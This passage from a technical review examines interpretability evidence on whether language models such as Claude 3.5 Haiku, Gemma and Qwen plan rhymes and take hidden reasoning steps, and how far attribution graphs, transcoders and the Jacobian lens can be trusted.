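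In Gemma 3 27B, the information that determines the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. In early layers, changing the activity at the last word switched the rhyme, while changing it at the line break had no effect. Around layer 30, this reversed. Researchers traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They altered the activity at the last word, recorded these heads' resulting output at the line break, and inserted only that output into a normal run. This switched the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activity at the line break in the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

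In *What's the plan?*, Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme when later words were blocked from attending to the line break, so it doesn't depend on the line break alone. It could also rhyme when they were blocked from attending only to the last word before the break, but blocking both seriously impaired its rhyming.

Ma and Rui tested patching on five pairs of lines, and the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The prompts they list also include the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Their test shows where the rhyme comes from but doesn't measure whether the plan shapes the line, so it is evidence only about forward planning.

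### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree about whether Qwen-3 plans, though their measurements largely agree. *What's the plan?* classifies it as one of the families that plan, while Ma and Rui found no planning site at the line break and Hanna and Ameisen found little planning in its couplets. Qwen-3 stores the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and retrieves it from there, and changing it there changes the rhyme. Whether this counts as planning is mostly a question of terminology. A poet who remembers that the last line ended in "-ayed" and looks for a rhyme near the end of the next line would usually be called an improviser.

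Hanna and Ameisen found that steered lines didn't prepare for the new rhyme, while *What's the plan?* found that they did. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in the prompt and kept steering towards the new rhyme, which strongly pushed the model to produce it whatever the preceding words were. That could hide a modest amount of preparation. *What's the plan?* removed the first line and stopped steering, which makes its test more sensitive. Hanna and Ameisen's test could still have shown an improvement, though, because the model produced the new rhyme only about 40% of the time.

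The steering methods also differ. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features that matched their rule for a rhyme sound. They say the rule misses many relevant features, so they had to steer the rest strongly. *What's the plan?* used the average difference between two groups of lines, which captures more of what distinguishes the groups, including differences unrelated to sound. The prompts may also matter. *What's the plan?* used ten common rhyme sounds, whereas Hanna and Ameisen used whatever endings their opening lines happened to have. Hanna and Ameisen also studied Qwen3, a model family that rhymes relatively badly. In the tests for *What's the plan?*, Qwen3 8B rhymed slightly worse than the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B.

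*Internal Planning in Language Models* found that how far ahead a model's activity carries information depends on the task, so differences between tasks are expected. For example, a model can plan one word ahead to choose between "a" and "an" but write a line of verse without planning it.

#### Comparison with Haiku

Haiku's planning features represented particular words, whereas the open-model studies of couplets mostly steered a rhyme sound. The claim that planning is universal from 1 billion parameters therefore does not replicate the Haiku result, although both use the term "planning". *What's the plan?* reports that steering towards one particular word, "night" or "light", changed that word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The paper suggests that planning for specific words may appear only in larger models.

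Models do differ in where they store the rhyme. Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B use information at the line break, but most other open models don't. Gaps in a transcoder can't explain this, because patching and average-difference steering don't depend on features. Size can't fully explain it either, since Llama 3.1 70B lacks the effect and Gemma 2 9B has it. Ma and Rui leave unexplained what sets Gemma 3 27B apart.

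Gemma 2 2B's improvisation on the carrot couplet is probably a real difference too, but this is less certain because Nainani and colleagues used about 16,000 features per layer, compared with 30 million in total for Haiku, and a smaller set is more likely to lack a feature for a particular word. Haiku's plan would probably have met their definition of planning. Suppressing "rabbit" left the opening "His hunger was" unchanged, so the plan would fail their test at "His", but it would pass at "like", where the next word changed.

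These results are consistent with the interventions on Haiku, because a small model can produce a rhyme by a different mechanism. But they make it unsafe to infer from Haiku that other models plan their rhymes. No open-model study has yet traced the influence of a particular planned rhyme word from the line break to a word that precedes it in the same line, as Lindsey and colleagues did for "rabbit" and "like".

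## How far attribution graphs can be trusted

The evidence for Haiku's plan to use "rabbit" comes from attribution graphs and from interventions on the features in them. The graphs describe a replacement model, so the evidence is only as reliable as the match between that model and Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues measured this match in several ways in March 2025, mostly on their 18-layer research model.

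| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model picks the same next token | 18-layer | 50% |
| Reconstruction error | 18-layer | 11.5% |
| Reconstruction error | Haiku | 21.7% |
| Completeness score, one prompt | 18-layer | 0.80 |
| Replacement score, same prompt | 18-layer | 0.61 |
| Correlation between graph influence and measured effect | Not stated | 0.72 |
| Similarity of direction one layer after a change | 18-layer | About 0.8 |

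### How much the features account for

When the replacement model ran by itself, without error terms or fixed attention, the version with the largest cross-layer transcoder (10 million features) predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of the test passages. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The two models would presumably agree more often on easier text.

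Reconstruction error is the average gap between the CLT's outputs and the MLP outputs it is trained to reproduce, relative to the size of the MLP outputs. It was almost twice as high for Haiku as for the research model, even though Haiku's CLT had three times as many features. The best-known results come from Haiku, the model whose CLT is less accurate. Errors can also be concentrated on particular prompts. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal.

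The completeness and replacement scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and prompt tokens rather than error nodes. Completeness covers only the direct inputs to each node and gives more weight to influential nodes. The replacement score covers whole paths from the prompt tokens to the output. Error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced back to one ends there and doesn't count toward the replacement score.

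The example in the table is "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The gap between the prompt's two scores is about as large as one would expect, because features that account for 80% of the input at every step account for only 64% of a two-step path (0.8 × 0.8) and 51% of a three-step path. Separate transcoders for each layer scored almost as high on completeness for this prompt, at 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement. Their paths tend to be longer, so each path is more likely to pass through an error node.

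Neither score applies to the simplified diagrams that most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because they omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about maths. Birardi and Paulo's figure of 30% for a hand-annotated Dallas graph gives some idea of how much can be missing.

### Whether the graph predicts the model's behaviour

A graph could account for most of the influence and still be wrong about the original model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in their graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed. They ranked the pairs of features by influence in the graph and again by measured effect. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

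This is good evidence that the graphs pick out features that matter, but weak evidence that any given edge is right. The comparison ignored the direction of the effects, so a feature that promotes another in the graph could suppress it in the model without lowering the score. The researchers also used constrained patching, from each feature's own layer to two layers later, which makes the graph and the model agree automatically on direct effects within that range.

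A stricter test makes the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compares all the later effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The squared difference between them was about 40% of the size of the effect.

The effects of a change in the local replacement model matched those in the original model less closely with each further layer. Their directions diverged gradually, but their sizes sometimes differed greatly. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes differed because the local replacement model uses fixed normalisation, while the original model keeps rescaling its vectors after a change.

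Larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error, but they predicted direction slightly less accurately and size sometimes much less accurately. So a CLT can get better at copying a model's activity without getting better at copying how the model produces it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with no error on its training text might work differently from the model and fail on unfamiliar text.

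They conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level". That is enough for some purposes, such as swapping Texas for California to test whether the answer changes to Sacramento, which doesn't require predicting the size of any effect. Estimating how much of Haiku's support for "Austin" normally passes through Texas does require this, and these graphs can't do it reliably.

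### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight on roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, which they had chosen themselves. That figure measures how often the method worked, not how often Haiku takes hidden steps. Haiku may also have taken them on many of the prompts where the graphs were unreadable. Even in the published successes, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

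A single sound example can still refute a universal claim. If Haiku uses Texas to get from Dallas to Austin even once, it is false that production models never compose steps within a forward pass. Selection matters here only if it makes the example itself less reliable, which it could, because someone who draws enough graphs will find a few that look tidy by accident. Lindsey and colleagues tried to guard against this by running interventions only after they had picked a case, so that the results didn't decide which cases they published.

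The nine case studies are existence proofs, chosen because the method worked on them, so they don't show how often Haiku composes facts or whether it handles harder problems in the same way. They provide even less evidence that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if a safety audit using these graphs found no problems, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed one.

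One reason for such misses is that the graphs show only active features. Haiku's features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppress them. The suppressed features don't appear in the graph, so the graph doesn't explain why the model was willing to answer. The researchers found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

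Grouping features by hand also makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same circuit, even when their simplified diagrams look identical. A broad feature sometimes doesn't activate on cases that a narrower feature covers. For example, a feature for US cities may activate for every city except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. A researcher studying "US cities" then has to combine several features, and the right combination may differ between prompts.

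### What frozen attention hides

Some of the failures come from holding attention fixed. In French, Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The graph has edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but it omits the crucial role of the "opposite" features, which seem to act by changing where certain attention heads attend. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample to their own method. They knew the "opposite" features mattered because replacing them with synonym features made Haiku give a synonym of "small".

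Attribution graphs fail in a similar way on multiple-choice questions. When Haiku picks option B as the year the Second World War ended, its graph shows that information came from the letter B in the list, but not why the model attended to B rather than A or C.

#### Splitting attention into pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to fill this gap. An attention head gives every earlier position a score, which determines how much information the current position takes from it. The score depends on the vector at each of the two positions. Each vector is roughly a sum of features, so the score splits into contributions from pairs:

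score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ · W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the current position, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the earlier position, and uᵢ and vⱼ are those features' directions. W is the head's fixed matrix. A large term means that this pair of features makes the head attend to the earlier position.

The researchers also had to work out which attention heads carry each edge. This is impractical with transcoders because a signal can travel between distant layers through many chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore used sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But they lost the linear effects through MLPs that transcoders provide, so an edge may apply only to the prompt being studied.

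In the French antonym example, a limited set of heads carried the change from "small" to "large". Features for "opposite" at the current position helped direct those heads. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features, Haiku became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to give words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible". In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended more to positions where a "correct answer" feature was active. The researchers couldn't fully explain how the model had identified the correct answer, because error nodes hid some of the inputs.

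#### A step that the researchers expected and didn't find

Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found that some attention heads respond when the stated colour fits the object and others when it doesn't. Feeding these heads "red" in place of "yellow" was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". They had expected another hidden two-step process, in which the model recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of it.

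The same heads appeared to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear evidence that the model had first calculated 23. So the model may need only one comparison to answer a question that a person would break into two steps. A graph with frozen attention couldn't have shown this. This result is a good reason not to infer a hidden step from the wording of a problem.

Frozen attention may also have led the March 2025 tests on the Dallas and rabbit prompts to overstate how much the model depends on the features they changed. To stop Haiku from repeating a name it had seen earlier in a passage, Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They think other heads normally compensate when some stop working. The constrained patching used in the Dallas and rabbit tests also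 froze attention, which would have prevented this kind of compensation.

The newer method doesn't fully explain attention either. Positions compete for a head's attention, and the researchers still have to search by hand for the reasons some lose. Anthropic has since added *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool for exploring individual attention heads. Outside the company, Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, developed methods for finding the signals that make heads attend to particular tokens.

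### A two-step circuit drawn as one step

These gaps leave a graph incomplete, but a cross-layer transcoder can also make a graph wrong by fully describing a computation that the model doesn't perform. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they knew its true circuit.

The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It has to decide whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. In its first layer, four neurons compare the inputs:

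e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. A single neuron in the second layer then computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The answer is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Computing it takes two hops, from the inputs to the comparisons and from the comparisons to the result. Cutting the connection between the layers stops the network from computing the answer.

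The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly using eight features in its first layer and none in its second. Four of the features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and output the comparisons and the final result at the same time. The other four activated when one of the pairs was equal.

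An attribution graph built from this CLT would show the inputs leading directly to the answer. The CLT has replaced the two-hop circuit with two parallel one-hop circuits, one for the comparisons and one for the answer, so it in effect looks up the answer instead of computing it in steps. Separate transcoders for each layer also reproduced the network perfectly, but they kept the second step.

#### Why the training favours the shortcut

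The cause is the CLT's sparsity penalty. Activating another feature in a later layer adds a new penalty, while having an already active feature write to that layer increases the penalty only a little. If one feature writes to four layers with decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty uses the length of the joined vector, which is √4 = 2. Four separate features, one for each layer, would have a total length of 4. The tanh function in the penalty can make the increase even smaller.

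The researchers suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer, so that writing to four layers would count as 4, but they hadn't tested this. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, another researcher found that a similar change made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers.

Attribution graphs are supposed to show whether a model composed its answer or looked it up, and here the graph shows the wrong one, even though the CLT gives the right output for every input. That may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the output. The researchers accept that their toy network may be unrepresentative, because a lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs. Ordinary text varies so much that a table might need far too many features, in which case the CLT would have to follow the model's real steps more closely.

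#### Signs of it in real models

The same bias appeared in GPT-2 small, where a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained under matching conditions, had evenly spread features. This fits the theory, since early features can replace later ones only if they can write to later layers, as they can in a CLT.

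In cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graphs of Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, nearly all the contribution to the model's top prediction came from features in the first two layers. In graphs from separate transcoders, the contribution grew steadily with depth. The CLT and the separate transcoders came from different sources, so something other than the type of transcoder may explain the difference.

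Another example is Gemma's completion of a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". With the separate transcoders, the completion seemed to rely largely on general knowledge. One group of features promoted forms of "sell", and another responded to lists of present-tense verbs. In the CLT graph, the features that promote "sell" connected mostly to features for individual words in the earliest layers, as if the model had memorised the licence.

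An intervention supports the first account. Suppressing the verb-list features made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell", and it had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. The model evidently has a general step that the CLT graph lacks. The researchers still call their evidence from real models preliminary, because nobody knows Gemma's true circuit and the separate transcoders could have introduced structure that the model doesn't have.

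### Which claims the error weakens

The Copenhagen prompt shows why this is hard to spot. Paths there average 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. The shorter paths are harmless, and even useful, where several layers only strengthen the same "Copenhagen" signal. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this interaction. A researcher who sees only that graph can't tell whether a missing step was repetition or part of the reasoning.

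Since this error removes hops, it mainly casts doubt on claims about shortcuts. In Haiku's Dallas graph, the direct edges from "Dallas" to "say Austin" could be part of the two-step route, flattened by the CLT, rather than a memorised association. An early "Dallas" feature would then be writing what a later Texas step produces in the model itself. The edges therefore support the retrieval view less strongly than they first seemed to. Researchers haven't tested Haiku's CLT for this bias, but Ameisen and colleagues trained it with the same form of penalty.

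The Texas step itself is less doubtful, because it appears between Dallas and Austin even though the CLT tends to skip intermediate steps. The same reasoning applies to the planned "rabbit" and to the lookup features used for addition. If anything, the bias suggests that Haiku takes more hidden steps than its graphs contain.

### Steps that exist only in the graph

A graph can also make the opposite error and show an indirect path that the original model lacks. Suppose a model goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", and "Texas" also becomes active only because it is associated with Dallas. Texas and Austin occur together so often that a transcoder could learn to use the Texas signal to detect when the model is about to say "Austin". The graph would then show a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin that the model never used. This mistake would cause no reconstruction error, so none of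 the accuracy scores would reveal it.

An intervention on the original model can reveal it, and replacing Texas with California makes this explanation unlikely in the Dallas example. Many of the smaller edges in published graphs have not been tested this way. An intermediate step supported only by a chain of edges is still a hypothesis.

### Circuits made of neurons

Another way to guard against invented steps is to build the graph from the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. A neuron graph has no reconstruction error, so it needs no error nodes for MLP layers.

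The paper's first result is that about 200 neurons were enough to explain nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the correct verb in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", where the verb has to agree with the right noun. The researchers set every other neuron to its average value and measured how much of the preference remained. Sparse autoencoders needed circuits of about the same size, but the comparison did not include transcoders. This result addresses the size part of the usual objection that a neuron graph would be too large and too jumbled to read.

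The researchers then traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of the model. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as Haiku's features. Suppressing the "Texas" group, which contained only two neurons, made the model name the capitals of other states. This is consistent with the model using Texas to find the answer. Suppressing each of the other groups also changed the top answer, except for the "state" group. In most of the 50 questions about capitals, altering a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead.

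This is good evidence that the Texas step isn't an artifact of the transcoders. But it comes from Llama, so it doesn't check Haiku's graph directly. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand and set the strength of each intervention separately. And because they froze attention when tracing the circuit, the neuron graph, like the transcoder graphs, doesn't show how the model forms its attention patterns.

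Researchers using the two approaches still disagree about how readable neurons are. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons much harder to interpret than transcoder features. According to the neuron paper, however, they only tried discarding weakly active neurons and didn't trace circuits through neurons with the method they used for features. Patel and colleagues' results in Gemma 2 2B support Ameisen and colleagues' finding, since GPT-5 mini could place far fewer neurons than transcoder features in meaningful groups. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an outside replication, supports the claim that the CLT can find interesting structure with little guidance, but it also found hints that sparse replacement models may divide up a computation differently from the model they describe.

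## Evidence from larger and newer deployed models

The neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B are weak evidence against the small-model objection. Two Anthropic studies address it more directly. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues compared Haiku with a smaller model. In July 2026, a team led by Wes Gurnee looked for hidden steps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models without using transcoders.

### Features shared across languages

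The size comparison started from the antonym example. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found similar circuits. They identified 27 features in these circuits as independent of language. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to survive pruning in all three graphs.

Researchers replaced Haiku's "opposite" features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time. This would be hard to explain if the model had memorised a separate answer in each language. The synonym features had to be about four times their normal strength before the answer changed.

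To estimate how common such sharing is, they used Claude to translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each paragraph, layer and pair of languages, they recorded the set of features active anywhere in one version (A) and in the other (B), and calculated

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one. If the English and French versions each had five active features and shared three of them, the overlap would be 3/7, or about 43%. Some features, such as those for punctuation, might be active in almost any two texts. The researchers therefore made the same calculation for unrelated paragraphs in the two languages and used the result as a baseline.

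Features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. Haiku shared more features across languages than the smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script.

This fits the trend in Qwen-3, where larger models planned more. But the comparison covers only two models, and each needs its own transcoder, so part of the difference could come from the transcoders. The overlap also measures only which features are active, so it is evidence that the larger model has more general-purpose parts, but not that it takes more steps.

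### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the hidden reasoning steps. "Global workspace" refers to a theory of human consciousness, but the researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, improves on an older one called the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a vector from a middle layer. Yang and colleagues had used the logit lens to measure recall of "Stevie". The logit lens relies on every layer representing a concept in the same form, which is roughly true of late layers but not of earlier ones. The Jacobian lens first translates the vector into the form used by the last layer.

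To find the translation, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the vector h at layer ℓ and position t would change the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one, t′. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over a thousand prompts of ordinary text:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

The lens then gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

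lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ)h))

Here W is the model's output matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by score gives a list of words for any layer and position. If J(ℓ) were the identity matrix, the result would be the logit lens.

The Jacobian for a single prompt partly reflects how the model is using a concept in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts isolates the words that a given state generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. This helps find hidden steps because a bridge entity is often a word the model could say but isn't about to say. The tuned lens, another method, learns to predict the model's output from a middle layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the intermediate step and show the answer.

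In one example, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copied sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", though neither word appeared in the output. The researchers then changed the model's internal activity to test whether it uses concepts like these.

### Swapping the hidden step

At each layer, every token has its own lens vector, which is a row of the matrix WJ(ℓ). Suppose v₁ is the lens vector for "spider" and v₂ the one for "ant". The researchers split the model's activity into

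h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + r

where r is everything the two vectors don't account for. They then exchange c₁ and c₂ and leave r unchanged. They do this at every position in the text, and let the model carry on computing. The basic swap uses strengths already present in the model, so it should push the model less far from its normal state than multiplying features by a large negative number.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. The table shows how often such swaps made the predicted new answer the model's top answer.

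| Test | Model | Size of test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | Haiku 4.5 | 50 prompts | 54% |
| Two-hop questions | Sonnet 4.5 | 50 prompts | 70% |
| Two-hop questions | Opus 4.5 | 50 prompts | 70% |
| One concept swapped in several kinds of question | Sonnet 4.5 | 192 swaps | 40% |
| The same, at double strength | Sonnet 4.5 | 192 swaps | 53% |

These rates are strong evidence that the intermediate concept affects the output. The failures are harder to interpret because the model may have used a shortcut, or the lens vector may have poorly matched the model's own representation.

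The successes could also be misleading if the "spider" vector points partly towards "8", because swapping it would then change the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers as well, starting at different layers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

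In another check, the researchers derived representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens. For each concept, they averaged the model's activity over prompts that implied it in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into a combination of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The first part contained about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it produced the predicted answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder worked on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers also held the relevant lens vectors at their original strengths. The lens therefore seems to find the small part of the representation that the model uses for the next step.

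#### The same swap in different questions

The Dallas experiment didn't settle whether the California features represented the state or only promoted "Sacramento". The 192 swaps in Sonnet 4.5 can distinguish these possibilities, at least for lens vectors. The researchers wrote several prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and swapped the "France" vector for the "China" vector in each. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent, and a vector that only promoted "Beijing" couldn't have produced all three answers.

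The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. Countries worked best, as they had in the 2024 tests of two-hop recall, and number words worked poorly. Failures were most common where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly. For number words, the model may do the calculation in some other form or represent small numbers in directions that don't match the lens vectors for those words.

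Another example, a choice between A and B, relies less on factual recall. The prompt listed past choices, the last of which was A, and told the model that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and then answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these representations reversed the answer in both versions. A stored association probably doesn't explain this, because "repeat" means A only in the context of the choices listed in this prompt.

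### A chain of sums and a planned rhyme

Opus 4.5 correctly answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. Solving this step by step gives 21, then 42, then 49. The lens showed all three numbers becoming more prominent together through the early middle layers. The number 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the model, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

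Liu and colleagues showed that the order in which entities become readable can be a poor guide to how a model recalls facts. This example is more convincing because activation patching showed that the three values affected the computation at the same depths where the lens detected them. It also differs from Haiku's addition of 36 and 59, where the model worked on two parts of the answer in parallel.

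Gurnee and colleagues tested planning with a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" and "light", the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light".

The new last word is weak evidence of planning, because the researchers made the swap at every position, including the one just before the rhyme. The change from "coming" to "morning" is better evidence, since it shows that a representation of the last word affected the word before it. This is backward planning, but over only one word, as in the "an accountant" test. In Haiku, by contrast, suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changed a word three places before the rhyme. The couplet therefore extends the finding to a newer production model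 but doesn't make it much stronger.

### What the model can still do without these representations

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed whatever was most prominent in the lens, instead of one chosen concept. At each position, across a range of middle layers, they found the ten most active lens vectors and removed the model's activity along them. They left alone the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid directly blocking its answer.

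Under the strongest version of this treatment, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its predictions on ordinary text changed much less. In a set of 14 tasks, it did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, and judging whether a text was positive or negative or whether a sentence was grammatical. It did worse than an untreated Haiku 4.5 at analogies, summaries, translation, trivia questions, writing sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. On school maths problems, its performance fell much less when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly.

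This pattern suggests that the model relies on these representations when it has to assemble an answer, but there are other possible explanations. The MLP layers amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, so removing lens vectors may do unusual damage whatever their role. Most of the tasks the model could still do also involve choosing between options or copying from a text, which may be easier for a damaged model. The drop in performance on trivia questions fits poorly with the researchers' account, since they list one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks.

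A more targeted experiment avoids these problems. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" and "French" while it read the question that followed. The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across eight passages.

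The same division appears with line lengths. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with line breaks in roughly the right places, which requires some internal estimate of each line's length. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same change turned an answer of 46 into 65.

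So the model can use information about language or length for routine prediction without relying on the form of it that the lens detects. Much routine prediction may therefore involve little of the step-by-step composition that the two-hop questions require. Retrieval could explain how the model predicts routine text, but not every answer it gives.

### A partly independent check

The lens needs no transcoder, so its results can't come from missing features, error nodes or cross-layer transcoders' tendency to remove hops. It also doesn't require grouping features by hand. The later layers, including their attention, respond to the swaps, whereas the tests on Dallas and "rabbit" held attention fixed. The results also come from newer models, so they can't be peculiar to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

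The check is less independent in other ways. Both studies come from Anthropic, and Gurnee was also a leading contributor to the Haiku study. Anthropic's researchers chose most of the examples, and all the models are Claude models.

The lens also has its own sources of error. It replaces everything after a given layer with one average linear map, although the layers aren't linear. It only has vectors for concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" can only appear as two separate words. This bias may make planned rhymes easier to find than other kinds of plan, because a rhyme is a single word. Gurnee and colleagues report that they couldn't make sense of some of the lens's lists.

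The lens also doesn't replace attribution graphs, because a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. Researchers can infer some of the steps from swaps, but a graph shows the individual hypothesized connections.

### Criticism and replications on open models

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. With two junior researchers, he tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

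Some of the results held up. The lens found intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts, and swapping them changed the output. A test with misspelled words also succeeded. But the results were worse for the experiments most relevant to hidden steps and planning:

- **Two-hop questions:** swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer directly worked better throughout.
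- **Poetry:** the replication failed.
- **Arithmetic:** the replication failed.

Nanda thinks the two-hop questions may have been too easy. A model might represent Paris as roughly "France" plus a direction for "capital city". Changing France to China would then change the answer without the model looking up a capital in a separate step. He doubts this explains the Claude results, because there the intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap. In some of the Qwen prompts he examined, the two swaps were about equally effective.

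He suggests that mistakes or a less capable model may explain the failures on poetry and arithmetic. His lens used 25 prompts instead of a thousand, but this is probably not the cause, since ten prompts worked almost as well in Anthropic's own tests. The poetry result may even be correct. Earlier studies had found that Qwen-3 models do little planning in their couplets, so there may have been no plan for the lens to detect.

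Despite these failures, Nanda regards the study as strong evidence that models store intermediate results in a form that many circuits can use. He found the order of the sums in Opus 4.5 and the change to "morning light" especially persuasive. He is more cautious about the lens, which he expects to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. He considers it better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

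The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is more critical. In the newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he points out that the older logit lens already captures much of the same structure, and that the researchers drew the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after seeing the data. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both points. These criticisms weaken the claim of discovering a distinct "workspace" more than they weaken the evidence from the swaps, which doesn't depend on the layers' labels.

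In a comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the version of Nanda's review on the forum LessWrong, a reader reported a small test of whether a lens for Qwen2.5-7B could detect that the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, while a method based on word counts in the model's written output scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. This is an informal result for one small model, but it is a reason not to treat a list of suggestive words as proof of a hidden thought.

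### What outsiders can check

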